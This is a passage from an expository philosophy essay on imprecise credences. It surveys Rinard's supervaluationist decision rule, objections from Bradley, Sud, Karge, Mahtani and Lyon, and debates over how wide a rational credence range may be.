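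Only the function with b = 1/3 permits the cautious choices, because there all the tickets tie with their rivals, but it supports neither preference. Bradley answers that a genuinely cautious person is not merely indifferent, and would still choose red if the blue ticket paid slightly more. Suppose that the blue and "not blue" tickets each pay $1.01. Red is then best only if b is at most about 0.330, and "not red" only if b is at least about 0.340. No value of b meets both conditions, so the cautious pair is now determinately impermissible.

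Bradley directs the same objection at two other answers to Elga. On Sarah Moss's view, a person with imprecise credences identifies with one function in her representor and maximizes expected value according to it. She may switch functions, but only rarely and not systematically, so she will not refuse both of Elga's bets in quick succession. Lennertz develops this view by explaining identification as accepting a proposition about probabilities. But a person who regularly made the cautious choices would have to identify with a low probability of blue for the first draw and a high one for the second every time, which is the systematic switching that Moss excludes.

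Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, proposes that people assess a present choice together with the choices still to come. A sequence of choices is admissible if it has the highest expected value, or ties for it, under at least one function. An act must begin some admissible sequence. A person must also avoid any act that could lead to an inadmissible sequence if another act could not, assuming that her later choices are permissible. In Elga's problem, refusing Bet A could lead to refusing both bets, which is inadmissible, while accepting it leads to an admissible sequence whatever happens next, so the woman must accept. Past choices don't count, so Sally's earlier refusal makes no difference to her choice about Bet B. Sud admits that this strategy fails in more complicated series of bets.

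With the extra pennies, Sud's rule not only forbids the cautious pair but also requires the blue ticket. Blue followed by "not red" is best for high values of b, and blue followed by "not blue" is best between about 0.330 and 0.340, so blue is safe whichever ticket comes second. Red is not safe, because "not red" might follow it.

### Is the cautious pair rational?

Bradley suggests that defenders of these rules could try to treat cases like Elga's bets differently from cases like the tickets. Both of Elga's bets depend on whether H is true, while the tickets depend on different draws. The cautious choices seem more clearly rational to Bradley when the draws differ.

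The pennies help to explain this intuition. If all the tickets depended on a single draw, red and "not red" would together pay exactly $1 whatever the colour, while blue and "not blue" would pay exactly $1.01. A cautious person would give up a certain penny, just as the woman who refuses both bets gives up a certain $5. With separate draws, neither pair has a certain payoff, so the loss is less obvious. But the ambiguous pair still has an expected value of $1.01 under every function, against $1 for the cautious pair. Rinard's rule depends only on expected values under each function, so it treats the two cases alike. A defender would have to change the rule to permit caution in only one of them.

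This comparison also weakens Bradley's claim that Γ-maximin supports the cautious choices even for someone who thinks ahead. If she adds up her expected winnings across both choices, as in the reply to Elga, she will foresee that blue leads to "not blue" and $1.01, while red leads to "not red" and $1, so she will choose blue. Without the pennies, the two plans are worth the same to her.

Rinard's rule leaves more room for caution when the unknowns are separate. Suppose the second marble comes from a different urn, also with 30 red marbles and 60 of unknown colour. A function can then give blue a probability of 0.2 in the first urn and 0.5 in the second. On this function, red is the better bet on the first marble and "not red" is the better bet on the second. If the representor contains such a function, the cautious pair is indeterminately permissible, even with the extra pennies.

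A defender could also deny that ambiguity aversion is rational. Bradley has no decisive argument against this but thinks it is awkward, because philosophers often use Ellsberg's problem to motivate imprecise credences, and the usual reasons for dismissing ambiguity aversion tend to count against imprecision too. It is less awkward for someone who argues for imprecision from cases where evidence is thin, such as the stranger's bag. That argument is about what to believe, so it still stands even if people should not pay to avoid unknown odds. The objection also does not favour exact credences, since, as Bradley points out, no rule for exact credences supports the cautious preferences either.

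### Letting the functions vote

Karge tries to keep Rinard's verdict on Elga's bets while softening the one on caution. Each function in the representor counts as a vote for the act with the highest expected value, or as an abstention if all the acts tie. The act with the most votes is "predominantly permissible", and its rivals are predominantly impermissible. If no act wins, every act is indeterminately permissible. In Elga's problem, about 71% of the functions count as votes for accepting Bet A and 57% as votes for accepting Bet B, so the woman should take both.

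In the urn problem with $1 tickets, the functions with b below 1/3 vote for red and "not blue", and those with b above 1/3 vote for blue and "not red". The two groups are the same size, so the vote is a draw and every combination, including the cautious pair, is indeterminately permissible. Karge thinks this is the right degree of permissiveness. But no function votes for the cautious pair, which is indeterminately permissible only because a draw gives every option that status. Turning down a free ticket would get the same status.

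The tie also depends on the exact number of marbles. Bradley remarked that people might be just as cautious if the urn held 89 or 91 marbles, still with 30 red. Karge does not work out these cases, but the calculation is short. With 91 marbles, b ranges from 0 to 61/91. Functions that set b below 30/91 favour red, and those that set it above 30/91 favour blue. The part of the range that favours blue is longer, at 31/91 against 30/91, so blue and "not red" win, and choosing red is predominantly impermissible. With 89 marbles, red and "not blue" win, so the cautious pair loses in both cases.

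Comparing lengths is itself an extra assumption. In a later paper, Karge acknowledges that one cannot count votes when there are infinitely many functions, proposes measuring the length of the interval instead, and leaves a rigorous account to future work. The result can depend on which quantity is measured. If one describes the woman's range by the odds on H (the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false), it runs from 1/9 to 4, and she should accept Bet A when the odds are below 1.5. Only about 36% of this range favours accepting Bet A, so the vote goes against it. Measuring by probability restores the 71% majority, but Karge's rule then gives the same advice as the midpoint rule in any choice between two acts whose payoffs depend only on H, because the winner is whichever act is better at the middle of the range.

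## How imprecise may rational credences be?

Rinard's rule gives a determinate verdict only when every function in the representor agrees, so its usefulness depends on which functions the representor contains. Adding functions can make a determinate verdict indeterminate, but never the reverse, because functions that already disagree will still disagree. For instance, the woman in Elga's example would determinately have to accept Bet A if her credence in H were [0.1, 0.5]. Adding functions that assign H probabilities as high as 0.8 would make this indeterminate.

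Suppose an agent's credence in H is [0, 1], the widest possible range, and someone offers her a bet that wins $1 million if H is true and loses one cent if H is false. Under a function that gives H a probability of 0 she should decline, so it is indeterminate whether she may accept. The same goes for any bet on H that could either win or lose money, however good the odds. Yet Joyce, Walley, Mark Kaplan and Brian Weatherson have all defended some version of the view that [0, 1] is the right credence for someone with no evidence. If they are right, people in that position will get almost no determinate advice from Rinard's rule. Rinard had argued against the view in 2013, before publishing the rule.

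### The mystery urn

The argument assumes the supervaluationist reading of the representor. Rinard allows that a defender of [0, 1] might develop a different reading, but suspects that no good one exists. Anyone who accepts the decision theory cannot reply this way, because the theory relies on the supervaluationist reading.

Candace will draw one marble from each of two urns, GREEN and MYSTERY. She is certain that GREEN contains only green marbles, and she knows nothing about the colours in MYSTERY. She should be certain, or very nearly, that the marble from GREEN will be green, but nowhere near certain that the marble from MYSTERY will be, since the marbles in that urn could all be red or all black. So she should be determinately more confident of drawing green from GREEN. Every function in her set must then give green from MYSTERY the lower probability, so none can give it a probability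 of 1, and her credence in it is therefore not [0, 1].

A defender could retreat to the open interval (0, 1), which excludes 0 and 1. Rinard answers with a third urn that holds 999,999 green marbles and one white marble. Candace's credence in drawing green from this urn should be exactly 0.999999, and she should still be determinately more confident of this than of drawing green from MYSTERY. So no function may give green from MYSTERY a probability of 0.999999 or more, but (0, 1) contains infinitely many such numbers.

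A credence range as wide as (0, 1) would also affect Candace's choices. Suppose she can have either $10,000 if the marble from the third urn is green or $10,000 if the marble from MYSTERY is green. If her credence for MYSTERY were (0, 1), MYSTERY would be the better bet on some functions in her set. It would then be indeterminate whether she may choose the third urn, even though only one in a million of its marbles is white.

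Miriam Schoenfield independently developed a similar argument that doesn't use urns. If Q entails P but P doesn't entail Q, someone with no empirical evidence should be more confident of P than of Q. For example, "the marble is green or blue" deserves more confidence than "the marble is green". A function that gives P a probability of 0 can't give Q a lower one, so P and Q can't both have the range [0, 1]. Schoenfield's argument doesn't exclude the open interval (0, 1), however, because every function could give P a higher probability than Q while both ranges covered that whole interval.

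These arguments rule out only the ends of the range. Rinard suggests that any number below 0.00001 or above 0.99999 is determinately not the credence Candace should have, but doesn't specify exactly which numbers remain.

### Why [0, 1] seemed right

Rinard discusses two motives for the wide range. One is the slogan "no evidence, no constraints." Without evidence about a proposition, a person seems to have no grounds for excluding any function. Rinard replies that ignorance calls for uncertainty, which is itself a constraint because it excludes functions on which Candace would be almost certain of drawing green.

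The other motive is ignorance of objective chances. If Candace knew that 30% of the marbles in MYSTERY were green, every function in her representor should give green a probability of 0.3. But if the proportion could be any number, for all she knows, it does not follow that her representor needs a function for each number. She can exclude the functions that give green a probability of 1 and still think that the urn might be all green, because she would rule that out only if she gave no credence to the proposition that it is all green.

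Joyce defends [0, 1] but also rejects this inference, with an example. A fair coin toss has decided between an urn of blue balls and an urn of red balls, and someone who did not see the toss is about to draw from the chosen urn. The chance of blue is already 0 or 1, but that person's credence in blue should be exactly 0.5.

### Four billion green marbles

Rinard's second argument is that someone who starts with [0, 1] may be unable to learn. Suppose that either all the marbles in an urn are green (H1) or exactly one-tenth of them are (H2), and that a person has no idea which. On the standard view of learning, she updates each function in her representor separately. If a function gives H1 a probability of x, a green draw changes it to

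x / (x + 0.1(1 − x)) = x / (0.1 + 0.9x).

Each green draw, with the marble put back afterwards, multiplies the odds on H1 by ten, so most functions soon come to favour H1:

| Probability of H1 at the start | After 1 green draw | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.999 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.9999 |

But the range as a whole does not change. The formula leaves 0 and 1 where they are, and every number in between is the result of updating some starting probability. After four billion green draws, a function that now gives H1 a probability of 0.5 must have started with odds of 1 to 10^(4 billion). That starting probability is tiny but greater than 0, so (0, 1) has the same problem.

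Suppose we offer this person a bet that wins $10 if H1 is true and loses $10 if H2 is. After four billion green marbles and no others, she ought to accept. But some functions still assign H1 a probability below 0.5, so on Rinard's rule accepting is only indeterminately permissible, and so is declining. If her range had started at [0.00001, 0.99999], five green draws would have raised the lowest probability to just above 0.5, and accepting would have been determinately required. If the lowest probability had started at 0.0000000001, she would have needed ten draws.

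The difficulty predates Rinard's paper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it back at least to Levi's work in 1980. The encyclopedia reports that it did not trouble Walley, who thought that someone who starts with no opinion should expect to end with none, and that a slightly narrower range allows learning. Weatherson and Joyce had also noticed the problem. Weatherson rejects the standard way of updating partly for this reason, and Joyce discusses an alternative.

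One such alternative, which the encyclopedia mentions, is to drop functions that gave the evidence an extremely low probability. This would work in the urn case, because the functions that still give H1 a low probability after four billion green draws all gave that run of draws a probability near zero. However, it requires a threshold for "extremely low", and choosing one looks as arbitrary as choosing a starting range.

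*Vague Credence* (Lyon 2015) gives a more radical answer. Lyon assumes that a credence should match the character of the evidence, so a credence based on vague evidence should be vague. Someone with no evidence about a proposition should then have no credence in it at all. This removes the learning problem, which assumes that such a person starts with a credence. Lyon admits to having no argument for the matching principle, and leaves open how someone should form a credence once evidence arrives.

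This answer also makes it hard to explain why Candace should prefer to stake $10,000 on GREEN. If she has no credence about MYSTERY, there are no probabilities for Rinard's rule to use. Rinard also says that someone with no evidence should have an exact credence that a fair coin, if tossed, will land heads.

### Where does the range end?

Rinard (2017) argues in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness* that any exact range is too precise, so even if [0, 1] is too wide, no narrower exact range is right. The top of someone's credence range for finding a four-leaf clover tomorrow might be 0.0001, 0.00009 or 0.000121, and choosing among these seems as arbitrary as choosing a single number for the credence. Even if all she knows about an urn is that from 20% to 40% of its marbles are green, Rinard thinks her credence in drawing green should not be exactly [0.2, 0.4].

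Sharp endpoints also give the decision rule sharp cutoffs. Suppose a woman with a credence of [0.1, 0.8] in H can buy a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. At $10, buying is determinately permissible. At $10.01 it is only indeterminately permissible, because the ticket's expected value is $10 on the function that assigns 0.1 to H. Buying remains indeterminately permissible up to $80 and becomes determinately impermissible at $80.01. If nothing about her beliefs or evidence makes 0.1 the right endpoint instead of 0.1001, nothing makes $10 the right cutoff. Rinard cites the 2015 decision theory to defend the supervaluationist model against the charge of incoherence, but accepts that the model has this problem with sharp cutoffs.

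Vague words raise the same difficulty. Supervaluationism avoids a sharp line between tall and not tall, but draws one between determinately tall and borderline. Philosophers call this the problem of higher-order vagueness. We can show the parallel by calling a number "high" if the woman is more confident that a coin with that probability of heads will land heads than that she will find a clover. Clearly 0.8 is high and 0 is not, but there seems to be no sharp line between the numbers that are high and those that are not.

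Adding categories doesn't remove the sharp line. One could recognise borderline cases, borderline cases of being borderline, and so on forever, but there would still be a sharp line between numbers that are high without being borderline at any level and all the rest. One could instead say that numbers are high to different degrees, but there would still be a line between degree 1 and anything less. Schoenfield and Kaplan hold that when the functions disagree, it is simply false that the person is more confident, less confident or equally confident, which puts a sharp line between the numbers that are high and those that are not.

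Rinard concludes that the only way to avoid such lines is to accept a principle she calls Insurmountable Unclassifiability. It says that one can't correctly sort every number from 0 to 1 into categories that each settle whether "this number is high" is as true as any claim could be. Some numbers, such as 0.8 and 0, can be sorted. But one can't divide all the numbers into those that can be sorted and those that can't, because that would produce another sharp line. Rinard means this as a claim about the nature of belief, not about our ability to describe it.

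An obvious challenge is to ask the woman about a series of ranges, each slightly narrower than the last, and note where she stops agreeing that the range fits her. Rinard answers that this finds a line between the ranges that fit and those that don't only if the woman says "yes" in exactly the cases where the range fits, and there is always a fact about whether she has said "yes". Together these assumptions amount to denying the principle. The woman might instead answer by holding up cards that shade gradually from red for "yes" to orange, or sometimes give a noncommittal reply.

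Rinard says that the principle requires a non-classical logic, without the law that every claim is either true or not true, and leaves developing one to future work. This matters for the decision theory, which counts "refusing Bet A is either permissible or impermissible" as determinately true because classical logic holds under every function. Probability theory would also need rethinking, since mathematicians normally develop it within classical logic.

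### A weaker reading of the set

Rinard proposes a weaker, "minimal" reading of ranges, on which [c, d] fits a person's attitude to a proposition if she is more confident of it than of anything in which her credence is below c, and less confident of it than of anything in which her credence is above d. Nothing follows about the numbers inside the range, so many ranges can be accurate at once. For example, the ranges [0, 1], [0, 0.8] and [0, 0.5] all fit Rinard's own attitude to finding a clover, though some are more informative than others. If Insurmountable Unclassifiability is true, there may be no narrowest accurate range, and so no complete description of what someone believes.

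Similarly, a set of functions is accurate if everything its functions agree on is true of the person, with one exception. The functions all agree that some number is her exact credence, but they disagree about which number. Rinard therefore disregards any claim that something exists if the functions do not agree on an example.

Rinard says this reading can accommodate decision theory but does not restate the 2015 rule. Under her general recipe, an act would be determinately permissible if it is best, or ties for best, under every function in at least one accurate set. If [0.1, 0.8] is accurate for H, buying the $100 ticket for $10 is determinately permissible. At $10.01, buying is worse than not buying at the low end of this range, but a narrower accurate range might still make it determinately permissible. There need not be a highest price at which buying is determinately permissible.

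In the earlier example, the choice was between a bet that pays 10 if H is true, a bet that pays 10 if H is false, and a sure payment of 4. On every function, some alternative is better than the sure 4, but no single alternative is better on all of them. Taken strictly, the exception would discard the claim that some alternative is better, and with it the verdict that the sure 4 is determinately impermissible. The verdict on refusing both of Elga's bets survives, because accepting both is better on every function. Rinard introduced the exception to deal with exact credences, so a defender could try to narrow it to keep the verdict on the sure 4.

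### Vagueness in the word "credence"

Mahtani instead concludes, in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, that people have credences but that it is vague which numbers they are. She compares a credence to a resting heart rate, the rate at which someone's heart would beat if they were at rest. There are many ways to rest, and the rate would differ slightly between them, so no exact number is determinately that person's resting heart rate, though the rate is determinately above 20 beats a minute. Similarly, someone asked to name a fair betting rate for whether a neighbour has a tin of sardines might say 0.352 but could just as easily have said 0.353.

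Mahtani answers the problem of endpoints differently. On her view, "admissible precisification" is itself vague, so there is no sharp line between what is determinate and what is not. The language used to explain that vagueness is vague too, and so on without end. Mahtani sees no obvious problem in this, but it resembles the endless hierarchy that Rinard rejects. To avoid a sharp line between what is borderline at some level and what is borderline at none, Mahtani would have to deny that everything can be sorted into these two groups, which is close to accepting Rinard's principle.

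Mahtani also shows that treating credences as vague doesn't require Rinard's rule. Her simple theory, which classifies acts as Rinard's does, implies that it is determinately false that someone has both of the cautious preferences in Ellsberg's problem, though many apparently rational people report having them. A supervaluationist could therefore choose a rule that refers to the precisifications themselves, such as a counterpart of E-admissibility or of Γ-maximin. These rules lose the advantage of keeping the orthodox principle unchanged, but they can allow caution or a free choice between two bets.

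Lyon treats both single numbers and ranges as imperfect models of something vague, and suggests a third model, a set to which probability functions belong to different degrees. A function that gives rain a probability of 0.8 might belong fully, and one that gives it 0.5 only slightly. Rinard had objected in 2013 that there would still be a sharp line between functions that belong to some degree and functions that do not belong at all. Lyon avoids that line with a membership curve that falls smoothly as the probability approaches 0 or 1, but grants that the curve's exact shape is arbitrary. Rinard's rule, however, still has to specify which functions count. Counting every function that belongs to any degree makes the verdicts as indeterminate as those of (0, 1), while counting only functions above some degree brings back a sharp line.

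Lyon also tested whether the ranges people report carry information. In an experiment, 350 people answered 30 questions about future events, giving a best guess and a lower and upper probability for each. Lyon averaged their best guesses, giving more weight to people with narrower ranges. This reduced a standard measure of forecasting error by about 7.6% compared with a plain average. Using the midpoints of the ranges instead of the best guesses reduced it by only 4.8%. People with narrower ranges apparently tended to have better evidence, and their best guesses contained information that the midpoints did not. These results concern the ranges people report and do not show how wide a rational range should be.

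### How much width does the evidence justify?

Few of these arguments determine whether a range should be more like [0.4, 0.6] or [0.01, 0.99], and much of the disagreement is now about this. Critics of wide ranges argue that any standard for excluding a probability function is partly arbitrary, so people who tolerate some arbitrariness might as well settle on one number. Defenders of imprecise credences reply that ending a range at 0.45 instead of 0.44 is a harmless choice about how to describe a vague belief, whereas choosing a single number means weighing conflicting evidence in one exact way without a reason to prefer it. On this view, general principles such as favouring simpler explanations can still exclude many functions, and the range should be as narrow as the evidence and those principles make it.

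Even moderate ranges can combine into a very wide one. Suppose a project succeeds only if five independent steps all go well, and each step has a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. If the representor includes functions that put every step at 0.4 and others that put every step at 0.8, the probability of success runs from about 0.01 to 0.33. A ticket that pays $100 if the project succeeds has an expected value between about $1 and $33, and for most prices in that range it is indeterminate whether one may buy it.

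Some critics conclude from such results that the ranges must be too wide, since people need to make decisions about long and uncertain projects. They can point out that good forecasters' exact probabilities do better than chance, even on difficult political questions. Defenders answer that success with one kind of question may not carry over to others, especially questions about the distant future. They add that a person who names a best guess under pressure need not believe it, and that needing advice about a project is not evidence of how likely each of its steps is to succeed.
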